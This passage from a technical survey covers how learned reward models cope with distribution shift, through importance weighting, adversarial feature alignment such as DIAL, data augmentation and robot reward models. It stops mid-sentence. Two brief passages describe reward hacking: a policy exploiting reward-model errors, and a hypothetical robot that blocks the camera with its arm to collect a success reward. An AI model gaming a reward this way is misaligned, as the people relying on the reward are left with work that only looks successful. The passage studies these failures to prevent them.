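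The experiments compared WPO with DPO on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, using five seeds each. They measured the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-turbo on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2. After training on 63,000 comparisons of responses written by other models, the Mistral model's win rate was 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO, and the Llama 3 model's was 33.8% and 28.2%. Scores on a second benchmark, MT-bench, were practically the same for both methods.

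If WPO works by correcting for shift, it should help less on comparisons closer to the policy's own output. Zhou and colleagues built a second dataset mainly from the starting policy's own responses, with some from GPT-4-turbo. On this dataset, the gain over DPO shrank from 5.6 points to 1.6 for Llama 3 but stayed at about 4 for Mistral. The evidence that WPO works by correcting for shift is therefore mixed, although the gain itself is fairly consistent.

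The OCRM experiments are less favourable to WPO. Ackermann and colleagues describe WPO as consistently improving on DPO in their runs, but it was ahead in only three of six settings. It was behind by 0.3 points for Pythia 2.8B and by 1.5 and 3.1 points on the chatbot task. Both methods got worse with longer training, so for the summarization task the table gives their results after a shorter run.

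Phuc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, argue that DPO and related algorithms can degrade because training gradually shifts probability towards poor responses that never appear in the comparisons. They reweight the loss by a ratio that, unlike WPO's weight, takes the reference policy into account, and they clip it at a maximum value to limit variance. They report better results than rival remedies, especially when regularization is weak. This fits the theory, since a weak penalty lets the policy move further and leaves more shift to correct. But a response that no comparison contains has no loss to reweight, so the weights can affect it only indirectly, through what the network learns from other responses.

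In *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*, Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead address a fixed target. Their method, IW-DPO, is for cases where users start asking different things or preferring different answers after the model's release. It weights prompts, responses and preference labels jointly, without assuming which of them has changed, and they found it useful across several kinds of shift. Unlike the OCRM weight, it can correct for changed judgements, but it needs some information about the target's preferences.

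### Click predictors checked against live tests

In advertising, unlike in language-model experiments, companies can compare a learned reward with what people actually did. The reward model predicts whether a user will click on an ad. Engineers train it on ads that the current ranking system showed, then use it to estimate how many clicks a new ranking system would get. The new system shows different ads, so the inputs shift much as they do in policy training, but the correct prediction for each user and ad should stay about the same.

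Reweighting is easier for ad recommendation than for language models in two ways. First, the new ranking systems already exist when the engineers fit the click predictor, and none of them is trained to maximize its scores, so none learns to exploit its errors. Second, a recommendation is a single ad instead of a long sequence of tokens, so the density ratios are less extreme. Improvement in this setting shows that weighting can make a learned reward more accurate under a fixed shift, but it provides little evidence about overoptimization.

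Radwan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Ads Ranking Models through Domain Adaptation*, want to estimate lift, the difference in clicks between the new system and the current one. With w as the density ratio, they show that

error in lift = current-system average of (w − 1) × (true click rate − predicted click rate).

If both systems show an ad equally often, w = 1 and any error in its prediction cancels when one system's estimate is subtracted from the other's. They therefore weight each example by |w − 1| instead of w. An ad that the new system shows three times as often gets a weight of 2, and one that it shows a fifth as often gets 0.8. With several new systems, they sum these weights and add a term for ads that the new systems would show at different rates from one another.

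They checked the method on one completed A/B test of seven new ranking variants, using each variant's actual lift as the truth. To measure how evenly a predictor recovered the true lifts, they took the ratio of estimated to true lift for each variant and divided the spread of these ratios by their average. The weighted predictor improved on the unweighted one by 17.6% on this measure. It does not penalize a predictor that overstates every lift by the same factor, and with only one test it is hard to know how far the result generalizes.

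Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, train one click predictor for all the candidate systems. They replay every candidate on past requests, train a classifier to tell which system chose each ad, and convert its outputs into density ratios. They then weight the training data by these ratios, capping the largest, so that it resembles an equal mixture of the candidates' choices.

In a simulation with known click rates, the benefit depended strongly on the size of the shift. The table below shows how often each predictor identified the best candidate and its average error in estimating the candidates' click rates.

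| Effective sample size | Best candidate found, unweighted | Best candidate found, weighted | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% of the data | 67% | 81% | 7.20% | 2.65% |
| 40% to 70% | 87% | 91% | 2.58% | 1.94% |
| 70% or more | 96% | 98% | 1.59% | 1.86% |

Weighting removed nearly two thirds of the error when the shift was large and slightly increased it when the shift was small. This is expected when bias grows faster with the shift than variance does. Even the largest shifts were moderate, because the lowest target for effective sample size was 25%, or about 5,000 of the 20,000 training impressions. The comparisons between robot states in the previous section had effective sample sizes below 2%. Separate predictors for each candidate did worse than a shared predictor at every level of shift.

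Malmir and colleagues then used live traffic from a large ad-ranking system, with five candidates that had each served real users. The weighted predictor picked the best candidate in 20 of 50 random subsamples, and the unweighted one in 18. The candidates were nearly tied, and the order of the top two reversed in 24 of the subsamples. Weighting reduced the average error in estimated click rate, a more informative measure, from 14.1% to 11.6%.

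A doubly robust correction reduced the error far more. This method estimates clicks from the predictor, then adds the weighted average of the predictor's errors on ads that users saw. The error fell to 1.9% with the unweighted predictor and 2.0% with the weighted one. With this correction, reweighting the predictor's training no longer reduced the error, although the weighted predictor still chose the best candidate slightly more often (44% against 38%). The correction also uses density ratios, but applies them to the final estimate instead of the training loss.

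Weighting cannot help with ads that the current system almost never shows. Malmir and colleagues call the share of such ads in a candidate's choices its cold-start mass. They propose trusting the offline estimate only if twice the largest cold-start mass is below the loss in click rate that the company can accept. With unlimited data, this doubled mass is an upper limit on the loss from choosing the wrong candidate, but a very cautious one. In the simulation, candidates close to the current system had an average cold-start mass of about 12%, which puts the limit at 0.24 clicks per impression or higher, while the unweighted predictor's actual loss averaged 0.0003. A company that followed the rule would send almost every set of candidates to a live test.

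## Training reward models on features shared across domains

When a classifier separates source from target inputs almost perfectly, reweighting leaves too few labelled examples to learn from. Feature alignment instead trains the reward model on domain-invariant features, which have the same distribution in both domains. An encoder computes these features from the input, and a small output layer turns them into a reward. For example, an output layer trained on labelled English answers should also work on Korean ones, provided that the encoder places good Korean answers near good English ones rather than bad ones, which can't be checked without labelled Korean answers.

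### An encoder against a critic

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, trained three networks together: an encoder, a label predictor that learns from the labelled source examples, and a domain classifier that predicts from the features whether an input came from the source or the target. The domain classifier trains to reduce its own loss, while the encoder trains to minimize

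label loss on the source − λ × domain classifier's loss on both domains.

The coefficient λ sets how much alignment counts, and with λ = 0 this is ordinary supervised learning.

Standard training software minimizes a single loss across the whole network, so Ganin and colleagues insert a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. In the earlier *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ. For example, raising one encoder parameter might increase the label loss at a rate of 0.3 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.2, the combined slope is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training lowers the parameter, but more slowly than the label loss alone would.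 With λ = 1, the slope is −0.2, so training raises the parameter even though this increases the label loss.

Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, with the target crescents rotated by 35 degrees. A network with 15 hidden units classified every source point correctly but misclassified some target points. When trained with the reversed gradient, the same network classified both sets correctly.

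The reversed gradient can be too small or too large. If the domain classifier gives a target input probability d of being from the target domain, the slope of its loss with respect to its raw score has magnitude 1 − d. At d = 0.999 that is 0.001, so the encoder gets almost no signal when the domains are furthest apart. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), a study of speech synthesis, warns that a single outlier can produce a gradient large enough to destabilize training, and cites capping the gradient as a remedy.

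Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, avoid the vanishing gradient by replacing the classifier with a critic that outputs an unrestricted score. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the source features to give them the target's distribution. This distance equals the largest possible value of

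average critic score on the source − average critic score on the target

over all critics whose score changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If all source features sit at 0 and all target features at 10, the distance is 10, and moving the target features to 9 reduces it to 9. A classifier would separate the two groups perfectly in both cases, but the critic gives the encoder a steady slope all the way. To keep the critic's slope near 1, Shen and colleagues add a penalty equal to the squared difference between the slope's size and 1. They apply it at source features, at target features and at random points on the lines between them. The critic takes several training steps for each step of the encoder, so that its estimate stays close to the true distance.

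### DIAL

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) applied the Wasserstein version to preference models in a method called DIAL (Domain Invariant Alignment for Language). They took Gemma-2b, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, removed the layer that predicts words, and attached two heads to the remaining 2,048 features. The reward head is a single linear layer, and the critic head is a network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. DIAL needs labelled comparisons from the source domain but only prompts and responses from the target domain.

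Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled source comparisons and unlabelled target responses, usually four of each.
2. Freeze the encoder and train the critic to increase the gap between its average source and target scores, minus the slope penalty. The experiments used three such steps per round.
3. Freeze the critic and train the encoder to reduce that gap, with a coefficient of 0.01.
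4. Train the encoder and the reward head on the Bradley-Terry loss of the source comparisons.

Step 3 uses no preference labels, and step 4 uses no target data, so no term in the loss directly places good target responses near good source responses. Still, in plots of the features from an English-to-Korean run, the preferred answers in both languages formed one cluster and the rejected answers another. Without the critic, training separated good from bad English answers but left good and bad Korean answers mixed.

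### Four transfer tests

Wu and Choudhury compared DIAL with a reward model trained only on source labels and with two simple variants of that model, one adding a text-generation loss on the preferred source responses and the other adding next-word prediction on the unlabelled target text. They also trained an oracle on target labels to show how much those labels would have helped. The first three rows of the table give accuracy, and the last gives Spearman's rank correlation with human scores. In the first two rows, the simple-baseline and oracle figures are averages of the published results for each subset.

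| Transfer | Source labels only | Better simple baseline | DIAL | Target-labelled oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 0.621 | 0.617 | 0.661 | 0.659 |
| Clean to noisy writing | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| Ten labelled examples to the full dataset | 0.845 | 0.748 | 0.920 | 0.999 |
| Argument fragments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.562 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

The language test uses questions and answers from three Reddit forums, with 1,000 test comparisons for each combination of forum and language. With that many comparisons, an accuracy of 0.65 has a standard error of 1.5 points. Averaging three seeds does not reduce this error, because all the seeds share the same test set. If two reward models disagree on 30% of the comparisons, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Several of the nine individual gains could therefore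 be due to chance, such as the 3 points for Thai legal advice, and on one forum in Chinese DIAL was a point worse than source labels alone. The average gain of 4 points is more reliable, because its standard error is about 1 point even if the three translations of each question count as one, leaving 3,000 questions.

The language and writing-style tests are unusually favourable to alignment because the source and target domains contain the same questions and answers, with the same labels in the same proportions. Wu and Choudhury made the Korean, Thai and Chinese data by machine-translating the English posts, and the clean data by having a language model rewrite the original posts in formal language, so every target example has an exact counterpart in the source. Real Korean users might ask different questions, and Korean readers might prefer different answers, but these tests cannot measure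 either difference.

For the third test, Wu and Choudhury drew ten labelled comparisons from CValues, a safety dataset, and used about 130,000 examples without labels. The ten come from the same distribution as the rest, so this is more a test of learning from few labels than of distribution shift. The oracle's accuracy of 0.999 suggests that safe and unsafe answers form two well-separated groups, and ten labels may be enough for the model to learn which is which. Accuracy depended on which ten comparisons were drawn. Two sets gave 0.965 and 0.943, but the third gave 0.852 with a standard error of 0.042, hardly distinguishable from the 0.820 reached by training on source labels alone.

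Only the essay test has domains with clearly different content. The source domain contains fragments of student arguments, 10 to 100 words long, and the target domain contains full essays of 200 to 600 words. DIAL closed about 14% of the gap between source labels and the oracle. The simple baseline with the text-generation loss did slightly better (0.562 against 0.556), but the standard deviations across seeds were 0.023 and 0.011, so the two are tied. DIAL was slightly ahead (0.577 against 0.567) on Pearson's correlation, which measures how well a straight line relates the two sets of scores.

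The benefit of alignment is clearer in a synthetic test, where the reward model sees a list of five foods, four from one category, and has to prefer the one that doesn't belong. A model trained on lists of fruit can succeed by learning to prefer anything that isn't a fruit, which doesn't help on lists of snacks. If the odd item is equally likely to come from each of the other categories, that rule is right 15% of the time on snack lists, compared with 20% for random guessing, because it never picks the odd item when that item is a fruit and guesses otherwise. On snack lists, the model trained only on fruit labels was 9% accurate, and DIAL was 46% accurate. Across all 20 combinations of source and target category, average accuracy was 32% with source labels alone and 56% with DIAL, which did better in every combination.

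### Aligning with the current policy

The same loop can treat a changing policy's responses as the target. Wu and Choudhury tried this on XSTest, a set of borderline requests, some of which a model should answer, such as how to kill a Python process, and some of which it should refuse. They trained a small Gemma model on 227 of these prompts for 20 epochs. After each epoch, they sampled one response to each prompt and ran DIAL with the original comparisons as the source and the new responses as the target. A larger language model judged whether each response had complied or refused, and the true reward depended on whether that was the right choice.

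In experiments with three seeds per method, the policy improved faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. As in the OCRM experiments, the baseline never retrained its reward model, so the gain could come from the additional reward training alone.

### The joint-error term

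The theory behind feature alignment goes back to a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, describe it as the foundation of many later methods. Leaving out the error from finite samples, it reads

target error ≤ source error + divergence + joint error.

Any two models in the same class disagree on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs. The divergence is the largest difference between the two fractions over all pairs of models in the class. The joint error is the lowest sum of source and target error that a single model in the class can achieve.

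To prove the bound, let h be the trained model and h* the one with the lowest joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The share of target inputs on which they disagree exceeds the share of source inputs on which they disagree by at most the divergence. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong there. Adding these up gives the bound.

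Adversarial training reduces the first two terms, source error and divergence. It does not measure the third, joint error, because that would require target labels, and it can increase this error. Zhao and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are successes. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are successes. A detector that accepts everything between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect on both. An encoder can align the domains by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the successes are in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. Whatever a detector outputs at any point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 1. The joint error has risen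 from 0 to 1, although source error and divergence can both be zero.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which unlabelled data cannot show which shared feature to use. Source inputs fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of a square, and target inputs fill the other two. If the upper-left inputs are successes, "left" and "upper" both predict the source labels perfectly, and each coordinate alone has the same distribution in both domains. But the two rules give opposite labels to every target input, so choosing between them requires a target label or an assumption.

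Wu and Choudhury prove a bound for DIAL that has no joint-error term:

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) × Wasserstein distance.

Here K is the maximum rate at which the reward can change with its input, and the error of a comparison is σ(R(loser) − R(winner)), which is 0.27 when the pair is ranked correctly with a margin of 1. In place of the missing term, the proof assumes that one true ranking holds in both domains. It also assumes that the same function gives a response's average error across its comparisons in both domains. That function depends on which other responses it is compared with and whether it is preferred to them, so matching the responses across domains is not enough unless the comparisons and their outcomes match too.

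The theorem also does not directly cover the method. It uses the distance between the original prompts and responses in the two domains, which training cannot change, whereas the encoder reduces the distance between their features. The proof applies to features only if responses with the same features also win and lose in the same way, which is the condition the joint error measures.

Wu and Choudhury acknowledge a failure of this kind. Suppose the source lists contain fruit with one vegetable as the correct answer, and the target lists contain vegetables with one fruit as the correct answer. The encoder should match the odd items with each other and the ordinary items with each other. But if it keeps only whether an answer is a fruit or a vegetable, and each comparison pairs one correct answer with one wrong one, then half the answers in each domain are fruit and the critic cannot distinguish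 the domains. The rule "not a fruit" ranks every source pair correctly and every target pair incorrectly. They suggest using more varied target data, which would make the shortcut harder to align.

### When success rates differ

Alignment has a further limit when success rates differ between domains. Suppose half of the labelled robot attempts (the source) succeed, but only 10% of attempts in a new kitchen (the target) do. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, a detector that uses them must predict success for the same share of attempts, q, in both. Its error rate is then at least |q − 0.5| in the source and at least |q − 0.1| in the target, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.4 for any q.

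*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this for any two groups and any method. The bound Zhao and colleagues derived for domain adaptation uses a different distance measure and is weaker, giving about 0.07 for the same numbers.

Training makes the source error small, so the target error makes up nearly all of the 0.4. A detector that is perfect on the source predicts success for half of the attempts in the new kitchen, and at most one in five of those predictions can be right. An unaligned detector might have done better because it would not have had to predict success so often.

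*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ between domains, and proposes matching the features within each class instead. This requires estimating the success rate in the target domain, and a later section explains how to do so.

This limit applies only partly to preference data, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Response quality can still differ between domains. A reward depends only on the features, so if the features have the same distribution under the old and new policies, the rewards do too, and a policy that had improved would have the same average score as the policy it started from. Policy training depends mainly on differences between responses to the same prompt, so it could still work, but engineers could no longer use the average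 score to track progress.

### Learning a reward from another point of view

Robotics researchers used feature alignment inside a learned reward well before DIAL. In *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017), Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever wanted a simulated robot to learn from demonstrations filmed from a different angle. In the imitation method they built on, a classifier learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner gets a higher reward when the classifier rates its behaviour as more like the expert's. If the expert and the learner appear in different scenes, the classifier can separate them by colour or camera angle alone, and the reward then has nothing to do with the task.

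Stadie and colleagues added a domain classifier with a gradient reversal layer. They also recorded unskilled attempts in the expert's scene, which lowers the base-rate limit. Without those attempts, all the footage from the expert's scene and none from the learner's would show expert behaviour, so with perfectly matched features the error rates in the two scenes would sum to at least 1. If half of the expert-scene footage shows unskilled attempts, the minimum falls to 0.5. The remaining conflict between matching features and classifying correctly may do less harm than in an ordinary classifier, since the learner aims to make its footage indistinguishable from the expert's.

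They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with five runs each: moving a point to a target, reaching with a two-jointed arm, and balancing a pendulum. In the first two, the camera angle differed by about 40 degrees, and in the third, only the pendulum's colour changed. The learner reached reasonable policies in all three tasks, and removing the domain classifier greatly reduced performance in each. Imitation from the learner's own viewpoint still did better. Training was unstable at first because the changing features disrupted the learned reward.

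When λ was too low, learning was slow and the features still revealed the domain, but when it was too high, the encoder discarded information that the reward needed. On the pendulum, the method failed when the camera angle changed, because the image has no target point and the aligned features kept too little information.

### Invariant relationships instead of invariant features

Invariant risk minimization, a method from 2019, looks for features for which the same output layer is the best one in every training environment. Successes can be more common in one environment than in another, as long as a given feature value predicts the same chance of success in both. The method needs labels from at least two environments.

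In a common version, the training loss includes a penalty for each environment. The penalty is the squared slope of the environment's loss with respect to s, a number that multiplies every score, measured at s = 1. Suppose a preference model scores the longer of two answers one point higher, which means it predicts that the longer answer wins 73% of the time. In an environment where the longer answer does win 73% of the time, the slope is 0 and there is no penalty. In an environment where it wins only 50% of the time, the slope is 0.23 and the penalty is 0.05. Training then favours features whose relation to the judgement is the same in both environments.

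Several researchers have applied related ideas to learned rewards, mostly in small settings. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) adds an invariance penalty to an imitation method related to the one Stadie and colleagues used. It reports benefits in several settings, but leaves images to future work and says that the link between spurious cues and reward hacking still needs to be established. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) offers a useful test for a spurious cue in a reward, which is whether a policy that optimizes the reward performs badly once the starting states or the environment's dynamics change. For language models, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) aims to reduce a reward model's reliance on response length and style.

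*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies strong reward models trained on a weaker model's labels and tests them on preference datasets not used in training. Methods that raised accuracy on the training domain could still transfer poorly. The paper's own method, ANCHOR, transferred better and kept its accuracy on the training domain. The datasets differ at once in prompts, response styles, labelling procedures and preferences, so the results don't show which difference a method handles. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) also treats changes in the implicit criteria for a good answer as part of domain shift. Feature alignment cannot learn new criteria from unlabelled text.

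### What to log

The source loss and the critic's distance can both fall while target accuracy gets worse. In experiments on recognizing handwritten and photographed digits, Zhao and colleagues found that target accuracy rose quickly within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The share of each digit differed between the datasets, as in the base-rate argument. Engineers should therefore save several versions of the reward model during alignment and compare them on labelled target examples, instead of keeping the last one.

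| Quantity | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of the domains | Train a new classifier on the frozen features and compute 2(1 − 2 × its error rate) | Stays near 2, so the features have not aligned, or falls to 0 while target accuracy drops |
| Source accuracy | Held-out source comparisons | Falls well below that of an unaligned reward model, which suggests that λ is too high |
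| The critic's distance estimate | Record it at every evaluation | Swings widely or keeps growing |
| Predicted success rate on the target | Share of target inputs above the detector's threshold | Matches the source rate although labelled target examples show a different one |
| Agreement between neighbours | Find the source examples whose features are closest to each labelled target example, and compare labels | Labels agree no more often than chance |
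| Spread across seeds | Repeat the alignment from several starting points | One run is far worse than the others |

Ganin and colleagues describe the first quantity as a proxy for the divergence in the bound. It is 0 if the new classifier does no better than chance and 1.96 if its error rate is 1%. The new classifier should be at least as flexible as the reward head, or it could miss differences that the reward head uses. The training critic is a poor substitute for the new classifier because the encoder was trained to make that particular critic fail.

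The neighbour check is the most direct test for the fruit-and-vegetable failure, where the closest source examples would all have the opposite label. For preference data, engineers can compare winners with winners and losers with losers. About a hundred labelled comparisons would reveal such a complete reversal.

DIAL needed different settings on different tasks. To keep training stable, Wu and Choudhury used more weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) for the noisy-writing test, a lower learning rate for the ten-example test, and a learning rate that halved every five epochs during policy training. Engineers without target labels would have to choose such settings without checking them on the target. If they have labels for two source domains, they can treat one as an unlabelled target, tune the alignment, and check the result against the labels they set aside. This check is informative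 only to the extent that the two domains differ from each other in the way the real target differs from the labelled data.

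## Data augmentation and domain randomization for reward models

Adversarial feature alignment removes features that distinguish the two domains, even those that matter to the judges. With data augmentation, engineers decide in advance what the reward model should ignore, then alter labelled examples in that respect and keep the labels. They can also make changes that affect the correct label predictably, and update the label to match. Each augmentation relies on an assumption about the correct reward, and if the assumption is wrong, the reward model learns the error.

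### What an augmentation claims

Most augmentations rely on invariance, the assumption that the correct reward is the same before and after the change. For example, dimming a photograph of a closed drawer leaves the drawer closed. Others rely only on knowing whether the change raises or lowers the correct reward, not by how much. Deleting the key step of a proof, for instance, makes the proof worse.

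A directional claim becomes an ordinary comparison with a known winner. For an invariance claim, engineers can copy the old label to the altered example, or mark the two versions as a tie. If the scores differ by Δ, the loss for a tie is

−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This loss is smallest at Δ = 0, and its slope is σ(Δ) − ½. For two versions that score 1 point apart, it pulls the scores together with a slope of 0.23. A correctly ranked comparison with the same margin pushes the scores apart with a slope of 0.27, so a false tie can cancel most of the effect of a correct label.

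Random cropping can lead to wrong rewards when it removes what the label depends on. Suppose a success detector judges whether a robot has inserted a peg, and 30% of the random crops leave out the hole. Successes and failures look the same in those crops, so if 80% of the labelled attempts succeeded, the detector learns to output 0.8 whenever the hole is out of sight. That is above the threshold of 0.6 that Robometer uses, so a robot that blocks the camera with its arm would collect the reward. Randomizing colours can also cause errors when the task is to pick up the red block, though it is harmless when the task is to close a drawer.

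### Cropping behaviour in time

Random image crops had already helped agents learn policies when Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, presented what they believed to be the first augmentation designed for learning rewards. They built on PEBBLE, a method that trains simulated robots on a reward learned from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. The score of a clip is the sum of the rewards at its steps. SURF changes the reward training as follows:

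1. Take a labelled pair of 60-step clips, draw a length between 45 and 55 steps, and cut both clips to that length at random starting points. Keep the label.
2. Draw unlabelled pairs from the robot's past experience, and let the current reward model predict the winner.
3. Use this prediction as a label (a pseudo-label) only if the model gives it a probability above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks.
4. Crop these pairs too, and train on four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

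The two clips need to be the same length because the rewards add up over time. At a reward of 0.5 per step, a 55-step clip would score 5 points more than a 45-step clip of the same behaviour.

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six manipulation and three locomotion tasks, with five runs each. A program generated the preferences from the true reward. With a few hundred comparisons on one manipulation task, SURF succeeded nearly 100% of the time and PEBBLE about 50%. On the window-opening task, PEBBLE needed 2,500 comparisons to match what SURF achieved with 400. These are gains in policy performance, which matters more than the accuracy of the reward model.

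In a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and using both worked best. Multiplying the robot's state by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 helped less than cropping, and adding Gaussian noise made the policy worse.

Pseudo-labels extend the reward model's training data to behaviour that nobody has compared, but a confident wrong prediction also becomes a training label. Whether a cropped clip still matches its label depends on the task. If a door opens at step 58 of a 60-step clip, a 45-step crop includes the opening for only 3 of its 16 possible starting points. The other 13 crops show a closed door but keep the label of a clip in which it opens. This mismatch is much less likely when reward accumulates steadily, as in walking.

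### Randomized scenes and how wide to make them

Domain randomization assumes that the reward label is invariant to many factors at once. A simulator renders the task with random lighting, textures, camera positions and background objects, and computes the correct label from the objects' known positions. If the variation is wide enough, the real scene should look like another random scene. Most of the evidence for this comes from policies and object detectors, so its benefit for success detectors is largely an extrapolation.

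The range of the variation matters. Suppose a detector uses the handle's position in the image to judge whether a drawer is closed, and the handle appears 10 pixels further to the right when the drawer is ajar. Half of the simulated drawers are closed, and the simulator shifts the camera left or right by a random amount up to some maximum. The real camera is off by 4 pixels.

| Largest simulated shift | Covers the real camera | Lowest possible error in simulation |
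|---|---|---|
| 3 pixels | No | 0% |
| 5 pixels | Yes | 0% |
| 10 pixels | Yes | 25% |
| 20 pixels | Yes | 37.5% |

When the camera randomization is wider than 5 pixels, a closed drawer's handle can appear at the same place in the image as an ajar drawer's handle seen from another camera position. A detector that compares the handle with the cabinet frame would avoid this error at any randomization width, because the handle and frame shift together when the camera moves. Wide randomization therefore pushes the detector towards the more reliable cue if the image contains one, but otherwise removes the information needed to tell success from failure.

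Engineers can start by measuring how much the target varies and setting the range slightly wider. They can then run the classifier test on randomized and target images. If the target images that the classifier identifies most confidently are darker than any randomized one, the brightness range is too narrow. If accuracy on unaltered held-out images falls as the range grows, the range is probably too wide. Park and colleagues tested different ranges for temporal cropping by letting the clip length vary by 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps in either direction. Every range did better than no cropping, but 20 steps did slightly worse than 10.

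Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 methods and noted that failures generated in simulation inherit the simulator's appearance, physics and list of failure types. Random textures address only appearance, so the failures may still be unrealistic. If a simulator produces failures by knocking the gripper sideways, the detector may learn to recognize the knock rather than the failure itself. Real failures also change as the policy improves, so a fixed list goes out of date.

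### Mixing human and robot video

Videos of people offer more variety than a simulator, at little cost. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, trained a reward model called DVD (Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator) on both human and robot footage. DVD takes two videos and outputs the probability that they show the same task. Each training example has an anchor video, a second video of the same task and a third of a different task. The loss is

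−log D(anchor, same task) − log(1 − D(anchor, different task)).

Each of the three videos comes from a robot about half the time, so the network often has to match a robot arm with a human hand. DVD rests on the claim that the reward depends on the task, not on the body or the scene. To use it, a person supplies one video of the desired task, and the robot's reward is the similarity between that video and its own behaviour.

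The human footage came from a public collection of 220,837 short clips, and the robot footage consisted of 120 demonstrations of each of three tasks in one simulated scene. Chen and colleagues then changed the scene's colours, the camera angle and the arrangement of objects. A planner chose actions by predicting video of their outcomes and scoring it with DVD. The planner's video model was trained on data collected in each new scene, so only DVD had to transfer. Training DVD on both human and robot videos raised task success by about 20 percentage points on average compared with training it on robot videos alone.

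A real-robot test of DVD used a new scene and 20 trials per condition. With a reward trained only on robot videos, the robot closed a toy kitchen door 5 times, no better than with random actions. Adding human videos of 2, 6, 9 and 12 tasks gave 7, 13, 9 and 10 successes. The increase from 5 to 13 is nearly three standard errors, but the differences between 13, 9 and 10 could easily be chance. More tasks did not reliably help in simulation either. On tasks unseen in training, average success was 33% with robot videos alone, 55% with nine human tasks and 46% with twelve.

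The real-robot tasks included pushing an object from right to left, while the robot's training videos showed pushes from left to right. Mirroring these videos, a common image augmentation, would turn one task into the other, so keeping the old labels would teach the wrong reward. If the labels were also reversed, the mirrored videos would be correct examples of the unseen task.

### Current robot reward models in new scenes

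Newer robot reward models start from vision-language models, which have already seen a great variety of scenes. Their training data still consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so developers create failures by altering successes. Liang and colleagues describe what each alteration teaches:

- Playing a video backwards teaches the model that undoing a task lowers the score. A real setback, such as a dropped cup, happens forwards in time.
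- Cutting a video short teaches it to give partial credit to an unfinished attempt.
- Pairing a video with the wrong instruction teaches it to check the task. A robot that puts the right object in the wrong place differs from a success in only one detail of the scene, and these mismatches don't train the model to notice it.

In a test on 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks and five types of robot, 27 models had trouble recognizing wrong placements. Even Robometer and VLAC-2B, which responded to them most clearly, detected at most half of the resulting losses of progress. For the best models, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, so a model can be good enough to select data but too weak to guide a policy at every step.

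The clearest test of visual transfer compares the same events seen from a good camera and from one that hides part of the evidence. Liang and colleagues measured how well reward models recognized rises and falls in progress, averaging the two into a score from 0 to 1. Hiding evidence lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.53 for Robometer and from 0.57 to 0.45 for RynnValue-4B, and nearly every other model also scored lower. When no view showed the task, most models that compared two images at a time still reported progress. None of the models could report that the evidence was insufficient. Developers could train models to do this by adding crops that hide the decisive object and labelling them unanswerable.

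The benchmark does not measure how much of the error comes from unfamiliar scenes, because it has no matching set of familiar ones. Two other tests come closer. PRIMO Bench measures progress estimates under changed tasks and scenes, and the evaluation set released with Robometer has 571 videos from outside its training distribution. The choice of metric also matters, because a score that only counts elapsed time correlates perfectly with frame order in successful videos without using the images. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that methods differ in their observations, goals and evaluation protocols, which makes results hard to compare across papers.

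### Mismatched responses

Text has no equivalent of a camera angle that engineers can randomize without affecting the content. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, avoid editing text by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. For each prompt, they take its own winner and loser and the four responses to two other random prompts. This gives 14 new pairs:

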